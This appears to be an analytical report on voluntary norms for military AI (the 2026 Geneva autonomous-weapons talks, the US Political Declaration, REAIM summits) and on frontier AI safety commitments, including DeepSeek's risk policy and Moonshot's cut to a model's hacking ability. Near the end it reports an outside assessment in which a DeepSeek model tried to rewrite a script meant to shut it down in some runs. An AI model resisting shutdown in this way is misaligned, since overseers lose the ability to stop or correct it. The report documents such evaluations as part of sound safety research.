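The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the draft. They decide by consensus, a rule that Human Rights Watch (2024) had already accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting. On the first day, Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak, and the parties never formally adopted an agenda. They negotiated informally all week and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

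The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Instead, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Inter Press Service that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed at Russia's insistence.

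Supporters of a ban disagreed about how bad this was. In a statement, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" (Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC (2026)). A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had put up many obstacles to a binding protocol, but that one remained possible.

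The outcome gives the campaigners' theory a little support. Russia and the United States could have vetoed any further work and did not, which suggests that they saw some disadvantage in being the ones to end the talks. But they gave up very little, because two more years of drafting do not stop either country from developing or using a weapon, and each can still block the result under the consensus rule.

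A government that wants to avoid a treaty can also cite voluntary promises as evidence that it does not need one, a risk that the 2018 signatories probably did not foresee. They made their pledge because there were no binding rules, and they asked governments to create them. The United States, which had launched a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, now offers voluntary norms as the alternative to binding rules, although the 2018 pledge did not create that argument.

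Rauf expects that if the next two years produce nothing, the states most committed to a ban will consider negotiating outside the convention, as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but they could decline to join it, and its supporters would then need another way to influence the armies most likely to use the weapons.

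## The 2023 political declaration on military AI and the summit texts around it

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 it drafted such norms for military AI as a whole. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers weapons and software for intelligence, logistics and personnel promotions. The declaration is a better test than the 2018 pledge of whether a promise can influence a rival, because governments made it and China, Russia and India did not join.

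### Four texts and their endorsers

News reports often confuse the Declaration with three texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. Governments there agreed on the *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). In it, they underlined the need to put responsible use higher on the political agenda and invited states to write national frameworks, but set few rules for how armies should use AI.

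The United States unveiled a draft of its Declaration at the same summit, which probably explains some of the confusion. It launched the final version that November. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a declaration with 20 principles. None of the four texts is legally binding.

| | Hague call to action, 2023 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Seoul blueprint, 2024 | A Coruña declaration, 2026 |
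|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57 | 58 by November 2024 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 since |
| United States | Yes | Yes, as sponsor | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | Not invited | No | Not invited | No |
| India | No | No | No | No |

The Hague figure comes from *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023). The total for the Declaration comes from *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), which takes it from the State Department's list. The host countries' foreign ministries published the other two totals, South Korea's in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) and Spain's in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

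China signed the text in The Hague, the vaguest of the four, and declined the three that went into more detail. Reuters reported China's support in 2023, in *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, but its later report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), describes the earlier summits as if China had endorsed neither summit's text.

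Russia's absence from the Hague and Seoul texts is not evidence of what it thinks of them, because the organisers did not invite it to either summit. DW gives the invasion of Ukraine as the reason for its exclusion from Seoul. The Declaration was open to more countries. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a senior arms control official said that the group did not include China but welcomed constructive contributions from any country. China and India therefore count as having declined the Declaration. Russia formally does too, although U.S. officials can hardly have expected it to sign.

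Support for the Declaration grew quickly and then levelled off. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, 47 later that month and 54 by March 2024. Only four more states joined by November 2024, although the total of 58 was about 30% of the world's states, close to the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect adoption to speed up.

### Ten measures the Pentagon already had

The Declaration lists ten measures, lettered A to J. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) review each measure. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks is an Army lawyer. They trace several measures to existing American policy, and the rest have close counterparts in it. The main sources are the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and its five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020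 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable).

| Measure | What endorsing states should do | Earlier US policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the principles | The 2020 principles |
| B | Use legal reviews and similar steps to comply with international law | The Pentagon's law-of-war programme |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior reviews under the autonomous weapons directive |
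| D | Take steps to minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" |
| E | Make sure staff exercise appropriate care | "Responsible" |
| F | Let their own defence staff audit data and methods | "Traceable" |
| G | Train the people who use or approve a system | Training rules in the directive |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" |
| I | Test systems throughout their life | "Reliable" |
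| J | Be able to detect failures and switch systems off | "Governable" |

Some of the wording is almost the same. The Pentagon promises "deliberate steps" in its principle on bias, and states that endorse the declaration promise "proactive steps" in measure D, a phrase NATO had already used. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) says that the first draft essentially restated other American policy documents. Negotiation with other governments added a few things, such as a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

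The selection effect is therefore built into the design. The United States wrote a promise it was already keeping, at least on paper, and NATO's members had agreed on very similar principles in 2021. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who welcomed the Declaration, calling its measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". Depp, who also supports it, warns that talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior. Endorsers such as Libya and the Dominican Republic may have had more to change, but they presumably have fewer AI systems.

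Outsiders cannot easily check whether an endorser keeps the promise. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, endorsers will release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each government decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks stress that measure F gives no one outside a state's own defence establishment a right to audit its systems. The endorsing states did first meet in March 2024, when they planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

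The Declaration may still be useful. Simmons and Hopkins argued, in the case of the IMF rule, that a commitment can hold a government to an existing policy when it is later tempted to drop it. The 2025 change of administration in Washington tested that argument.

### China, Russia and India since 2023

The Declaration mostly concerns procedures inside armed forces, such as testing, training and legal review. Monitors cannot observe these the way they can find a minefield or the remains of a cluster bomb, so they cannot tell whether the Chinese military tests its software more carefully than it did in 2022. The best available evidence about states that have not endorsed the Declaration is what they publish, how they vote and which systems they are known to be building, but it is a poor substitute for observing their procedures directly.

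Before the Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) said that relevant weapon systems must be under human control, that efforts must be made to let humans suspend them at any time, and that countries should not seek absolute military advantage. After the Declaration, China's submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), repeated the points about human control and military advantage. It also proposed a system for testing and assessing military AI according to risk, which resembles the Declaration's measure I.

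That proposal is the strongest sign that the Declaration influenced Chinese policy, but it is a weak one. The 2021 paper had already recommended training operators and regulating systems in tiers, so China could have arrived at risk-based testing on its own. The newer document also leaves out two of the 2021 paper's stricter points, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time and self-restraint in research.

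China's military AI programme does not seem to have slowed. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 to speed up development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (Yuan, 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found significant investment and apparent progress over the several years to June 2024, but cautions that it is hard to establish where either the Chinese or the American military stands. In February 2026 a Chinese official said the country would keep bringing AI into its forces while avoiding an arms race.

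Russia has shown no sign of moving towards the Declaration. In late 2025 it opposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, Russia has begun to use weapons that pick their own targets, but the war alone would explain that.

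India's position is harder to interpret. It neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it was less hostile than Russia. But the Assembly began voting on military AI in general only in December 2024, so there is no earlier Indian vote to compare. India has endorsed none of the four texts, and Depp noted in 2024 that India had made no statement about human control of its nuclear weapons.

Pakistan, India's nuclear-armed neighbour, moved further than any of these three. Depp also listed it as having neither signed the Declaration nor made a statement on nuclear control. Six months later it endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which includes such a statement, and it has since endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Pakistan evidently preferred a text from a South Korean summit to one from Washington. But because it joined a later pledge, its case is not evidence that pledges change the conduct of states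 that stay out.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The strongest candidate for spillover involves a clause on human control of nuclear weapons that does not appear in the final Declaration. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States repeated this wording in its February 2023 draft as a standard for every state, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, wanted countries without nuclear weapons to adopt it too. VOA quotes her as saying that the more countries did so, "the more we can make it a real norm for all countries".

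The clause was gone by November. According to Su and colleagues, American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp says the clause was dropped because many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. Reluctance among states willing to sign, rather than Chinese or Russian opposition, therefore led to its removal.

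The clause on human control over decisions about nuclear weapons returned in the Seoul blueprint in September 2024. The full text, in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), makes the clause "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which presumably made it easier for non-nuclear states to accept. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint. The White House had previously disclosed that China refused to limit decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

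China agreed to something similar two months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary repeated the point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

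The Declaration cannot have been the direct cause, because the clause had been removed from it a year earlier. It may have helped indirectly. The American draft introduced the wording to many more governments, 61 of them accepted it in Seoul, and China's refusal then made headlines. This sequence and its timing are consistent with pressure from stigma.

The wording fits less well with the idea that pressure from the summit changed China's position, since one would then expect China to have accepted more of the summit's language. The Seoul clause requires humans to stay involved both in a nuclear decision and in the actions that inform it, which would seem to include analyzing early-warning data. Under the Lima statement, software could report that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

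In the Lima statement, the two leaders also agreed to develop "AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China had used the same phrase in its 2021 position paper, more than a year before the American draft. That paper also required human control of weapon systems in general. China could therefore accept the statement without changing its published policy.

Bilateral bargaining explains China's delay better than existing policy does. If China already believed in human control, it could have said so in Seoul, or when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. At Woodside the two leaders agreed to work on AI risk together. Their governments then held talks on AI and co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and the American readout presents the nuclear statement as building on those talks and resolutions. GZERO Media's *China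 says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the Lima meeting. China may have been unwilling to discuss its nuclear forces in a summit text that others had drafted, and more willing to do so as a concession from one leader to another.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser how China had gone from refusing in Seoul to agreeing in Lima. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making. When pressed, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that there was one now. He did not mention the Declaration or the Seoul blueprint. His silence about the summits is not strong evidence that they had no influence, because he had reason to credit his own president's diplomacy. But nothing from the Chinese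 side suggests that the summits influenced China's decision either.

The Lima statement looks like a bargain between two governments over a principle that China already found acceptable. The summits may have made China's earlier silence more awkward. China became willing to state the principle, but is not known to have changed its behavior. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI.

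The sides reversed in the next vote on the subject. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Britain, France and the United States, which had written the 2022 promise, voted against, as did Russia. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution went further than the promise by also calling on states to publish national policies on human control, so a vote against it does not amount to abandoning the promise. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, thinks the nuclear powers opposed it to avoid commitments that might later constrain them. Still, it is difficult to press China to accept a norm while voting against a UN text about it.

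### China's reasons for staying out

China officially holds that rules for military AI should come from the United Nations. At the 2023 Hague summit it recommended working through the UN, and a November 2025 government white paper gave the organisation "a pivotal role" in governing fields such as AI, according to China Daily (2025).

Chinese officials have been less forthcoming about particular texts. Fox News (2024) reported that after the Seoul summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not say why China had withheld its support and instead pointed to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the state-run Global Times accused foreign media of hyping the refusal and listed principles that sound much like the blueprint's, including a "people-centered approach".

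A fuller explanation of China's refusal to sign appeared after the A Coruña summit, though not from the government. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*. Jin wrote that China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use", feared that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance, and needed room to develop its own military AI while catching up. Officials would have been unlikely to volunteer the last reason, which is an ordinary military motive.

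China's preference for the UN is probably sincere, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because China signed the Hague call to action, which was not a UN document either. The call also demanded less than the later texts. In 2023, Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options, and China's record since then fits that view well.

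Dislike of American leadership might also have kept China out of the Declaration. The A Coruña summit is a rough test of this, since Spain hosted it and the United States did not sign. China did not sign either, so American sponsorship was probably not its main objection. However, the American refusal also meant that signing would have bound China but not its chief rival.

### A Coruña, February 2026

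The Spanish summit went into more practical detail than earlier summits. Its principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 (41%) signed at the summit. In Seoul, 61 of just over 90 had endorsed the blueprint, about two-thirds. Waldersee gives two reasons for the drop. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The tension might pass with a change of politics, but the discomfort suggests that voluntary pledges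 lose supporters as they become specific enough to matter.

Competition from the UN may also have discouraged some governments from signing. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that the REAIM series was "at an inflection point" as UN processes grow (UNIDIR, 2026). A government that expected the real negotiations to happen at the UN had less reason to sign the summit text in Spain.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the signatories' position as a "prisoner's dilemma". He said governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves if their adversaries don't. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, and concluded that the Netherlands had to develop AI faster as well as use it responsibly. Here too, outsiders seem to be influencing the signatories at least as much as the signatories are influencing them.

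Ten more states have endorsed the summit's declaration since the meeting. Its endorsers now include Norway and the Philippines, both American allies, although the United States itself refused to endorse it. Depp had named the two countries in 2024 as priorities for American diplomacy because neither had signed the Political Declaration.

### Washington's retreat from its own norm

The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the Political Declaration, but it has largely stopped promoting an international norm. In late 2025 it voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against the UN resolution on military AI, and in February 2026 it declined to sign the summit text in A Coruña. Also in 2026, it opposed the creation of a UN scientific panel on AI, which an American diplomat called "a significant overreach", Newsday reported. The measure passed by 117 votes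 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia.

These decisions could reflect hostility to the UN and to multilateral texts generally, rather than a change of mind about testing or training. American domestic policy offers some support for this reading, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is still in force and still requires the senior reviews behind measure C.

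The most visible change at home concerns suppliers. Hegseth's January 2026 order on AI contracts, which led to the dispute with Anthropic, does not contradict the Declaration, which does not cover limits that companies set for their customers. But the order's standard of any lawful use shows that the department now treats the law as the proper boundary. Several of the Declaration's ten measures, such as those on bias and well-defined uses, go beyond what the law requires. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the Pentagon still applies all of them, because the Declaration does not provide for an outside audit.

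The evidence for Simmons and Hopkins's argument that commitments hold governments to their policies is therefore mixed. The domestic rules that existed before the Declaration have survived at least in part. The Declaration added promises to engage the rest of the world and promote the measures, and the United States seems to have neglected those promises. American landmine policy followed a similar pattern.

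The American retreat makes it easier for other countries to stay out. In 2024 American officials were publicly urging China and Russia to promise human control of nuclear weapons. Since then, any government that criticises China for not signing has had to explain why the United States did not sign either. Jin takes advantage of this in a *Beijing Daily* article that devotes at least as much space to America's motives for refusing as to China's.

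It also makes a promise less able to reassure a rival, as the rebels' landmine pledge apparently did in Sudan. In its papers, China repeatedly warns against the pursuit of absolute military advantage, a concern largely about the United States. An American promise of restraint might have eased that concern if China had believed it, but China has less reason to believe a sponsor that votes against the next version of its own norm.

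The voluntary norm on military AI has lost its most powerful sponsor, the United States. A norm can survive without US support, as the landmine ban did, but that ban had dedicated campaigners and a group of governments determined to press outsiders to join. The military AI norm has the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña text, but it has no movement of its own, because campaigners mostly want a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the American draft of 2023 "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because it competed with the treaty that the campaign was seeking.

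## The 2024 Seoul safety commitments and the AI companies outside them

It is easier to check whether an AI company has published a safety framework than whether an army tests its software properly. A safety framework sets out how a developer tests its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if a model is dangerous. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have since become leading Chinese developers of AI models, were not among them.

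### What the companies promised

Each signatory had to publish its framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires the framework to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company will keep its models below them. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

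Each company that signed the Seoul commitments sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The commitments call for input from its home government only "as appropriate", and they let the company withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. No outside body checks whether it keeps its promise.

The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leaders could sign without taking on any obligations for its current models. Several Chinese developers are in roughly that position.

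The only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists it with South Korea's Naver and Samsung as the Asian signatories. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20: the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the American start-up Magic. The British government added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

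The Chinese government kept more distance than these companies did. The law firm Freshfields notes that China was not among the 27 countries that agreed with the European Union in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds.

### What the signatories did

Outsiders can only copy what signatories do, and some of the most important signatories had published safety frameworks before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. Naver and Magic followed later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the pledge's deadline. No law yet required them to, so the timing is good evidence that the pledge changed what at least some signatories published.

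xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered future models and not those it already offered. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published one in August 2025.

The evaluation group METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one, including the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Some may have published a framework since, but laws in Europe and California now require many developers to have one, so later frameworks are weaker evidence that the pledge worked.

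Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. Holding back a model that crosses a threshold is harder, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has faced that choice. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers made another demanding promise, to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

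### The White House commitments

The Seoul commitments do not seem to have been studied in as much detail as a similar set of promises that companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024.

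The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The average on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, that means only eight positive scores out of a possible 48:

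8 ÷ (3 × 16) ≈ 17%

The Seoul commitments include the same promise to protect model weights as the White House commitments, which ten of the 20 Seoul signatories had also made. Those ten companies' record on protecting weights before 2025 was therefore a weak example for companies that had not signed.

Actual compliance was probably better than 53%. A zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies may have done more than they disclosed. They had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights. A few of the companies hardly develop models, so some of the commitments did not fit them.

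The scores do not show that the promises caused the good behavior either. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. This could be a selection effect, or those companies may have had larger safety teams. Wang and colleagues did not score any company that had not signed, so their study does not directly compare signatories with non-signatories.

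### The companies outside

Most leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments, so the most important non-signatories are Chinese. A few American start-ups, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, were founded after the commitments were announced in May 2024.

It is not publicly known whether the organisers invited DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or any of the other companies in the table below. Chinese companies were evidently welcome, since Zhipu was in the first group of signatories and two more joined later. The companies in the table were therefore probably eligible, which would make them decliners, but there is no evidence that any of them considered the commitments and refused. DeepSeek was still little known outside China at the time.

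| Company | Safety framework | Published tests for severe risks | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, December 2026 | Outside assessment, November 2026 | Advanced models may now be capable of causing systemic harm |
| Moonshot | No, only a principle on hacking ability, October 2026 | Its own hacking test, October 2026 | Open models should not extend the frontier of hacking ability |
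| Alibaba | None known | None known | None known |
| Tencent | None known | None known | None known |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | None known |
| Baidu | None known | None known | None known |
| StepFun | None known | None known | None known |

Alibaba and Tencent have also announced new restrictions to curb misuse, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The article gives no details of these restrictions, and the newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

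The most systematic figures on Chinese disclosure come from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by the seven companies in the table and two Seoul signatories, Z.ai and MiniMax. Only 31 models had a published safety result that could be matched to them, and only nine of those had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models.

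These numbers probably make the companies look worse than they are. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so many of the models must have been minor versions that posed little risk. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Still, more than two years after Seoul, Chinese developers did not normally publish severe-risk tests. The published totals do not show whether the two signatories did better than the rest.

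### Promises made in China

Many of these companies had by then made a safety promise at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body set up under government guidance. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as Zhipu, which had also signed the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of advanced AI.

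Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in January 2025 that Chinese companies were converging with Western ones on such promises. The timing is consistent with this, since the Chinese commitments came seven months after Seoul and shortly before the French summit. But the parts they share with Seoul, such as attack testing and openness, were already common in the industry. The Chinese text had no equivalent of Seoul's most demanding parts, the published thresholds and the promise to stop, so if its drafters copied Seoul, they left out the provisions that made it different from earlier pledges.

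China's government was also developing its own policy. TC260, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and has updated it every year since. Companies had reason to show that they took the government's concerns seriously, regardless of what happened in Seoul.

For a while those concerns mostly differed from the ones in the Seoul commitments. As recently as July 2026, a state-led effort to build a safety benchmark for AI models was addressing problems such as data leaks and false statements (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). But the official framework now covers some of the same risks as the Seoul commitments. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. According to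 its preface, AI is making cyberattacks more automated, and AI systems that improve themselves might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

In July 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework much closer to the Seoul model. It defines "red lines" that a model must not cross, which serve the same purpose as Seoul's thresholds for intolerable risk, and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Neither organisation had signed in Seoul, so the framework is better evidence of imitation than the 2024 industry commitments. But they may have imitated the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the summit rather than the pledge itself.

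### DeepSeek's risk policy

The idea reached a leading non-signatory on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks. DeepSeek releases many of its models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the best existing ones, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026):

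| Tier | The new model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Measures to reduce the risk, an analysis against red lines and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines and approval by the committee |

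DeepSeek will also test, without its website's protective filters, every model it plans to release openly, because downloaded weights don't include them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技.

DeepSeek's policy does much of what Seoul asks for, about 22 months after the signatories' deadline. It has thresholds, a way to reduce risk and a rule against releasing a model that remains too dangerous. It is weaker in other ways. The Seoul promise covers both developing and releasing a dangerous model, while DeepSeek's known rules for stopping concern release. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analysis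 for the most capable models. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's staff, although it can invite outside experts.

A week earlier, an outside organisation, Concordia AI, had published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which assessed severe risks from one of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no right to review or change the findings, according to the report. In one test, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did this in 40% of runs without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek risked embarrassment by commissioning an assessment on these terms, so its interest in severe risks does not seem to be only for show.

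DeepSeek says it issued the policy because model capabilities have risen sharply and a growing body of research suggests advanced models could cause systemic harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a notice in a Chinese business newspaper. None of the reports on the policy mentions the Seoul commitments as a reason. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to the red lines in the latest version of the Concordia and Shanghai framework. If so, the Seoul approach may have reached DeepSeek through Chinese experts who had adapted it, the kind of imitation one would expect when a practice becomes a professional standard. DeepSeek may also have drawn on the European Union's code of practice for AI, because its four risk areas nearly match those in the code.

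Government policy probably mattered as well, since DeepSeek published its rules less than three months after the official framework's warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control. But neither government policy nor the Seoul commitments can be the whole explanation, because only DeepSeek is known to have published a full framework. Every company in the table of non-signatories faces the same Chinese government, and Alibaba and ByteDance could have copied the Seoul commitments just as easily. Something particular to DeepSeek must have made the difference, possibly its wish to keep publishing its strongest models openly, which is easier to defend with a written policy on when doing so is safe.

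The policy is too new to know whether DeepSeek will follow it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether AI companies in general will keep safety promises they write themselves once those promises conflict with their commercial interests.

### Moonshot reduces a model's hacking ability

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, took a more concrete step in October 2026. While preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, it found that the new model had become very good at hacking, though nobody had set out to train it for this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a close reading of the company's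 announcement.

Moonshot then measured the difference with a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the model chooses. It gets three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
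| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Comparing the same model with and without the removal isolates the effect of the measure, which is rare in AI safety. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But hacking ability had risen by 57.2 points since Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

The removal therefore slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's open models but did not stop it. K3.1 Pro came out slightly behind DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have beaten it without the removal. Under the rules that DeepSeek published six weeks later, that change in rank could be the difference between tier L2 and tier L1. All of these figures come from Moonshot's own test.

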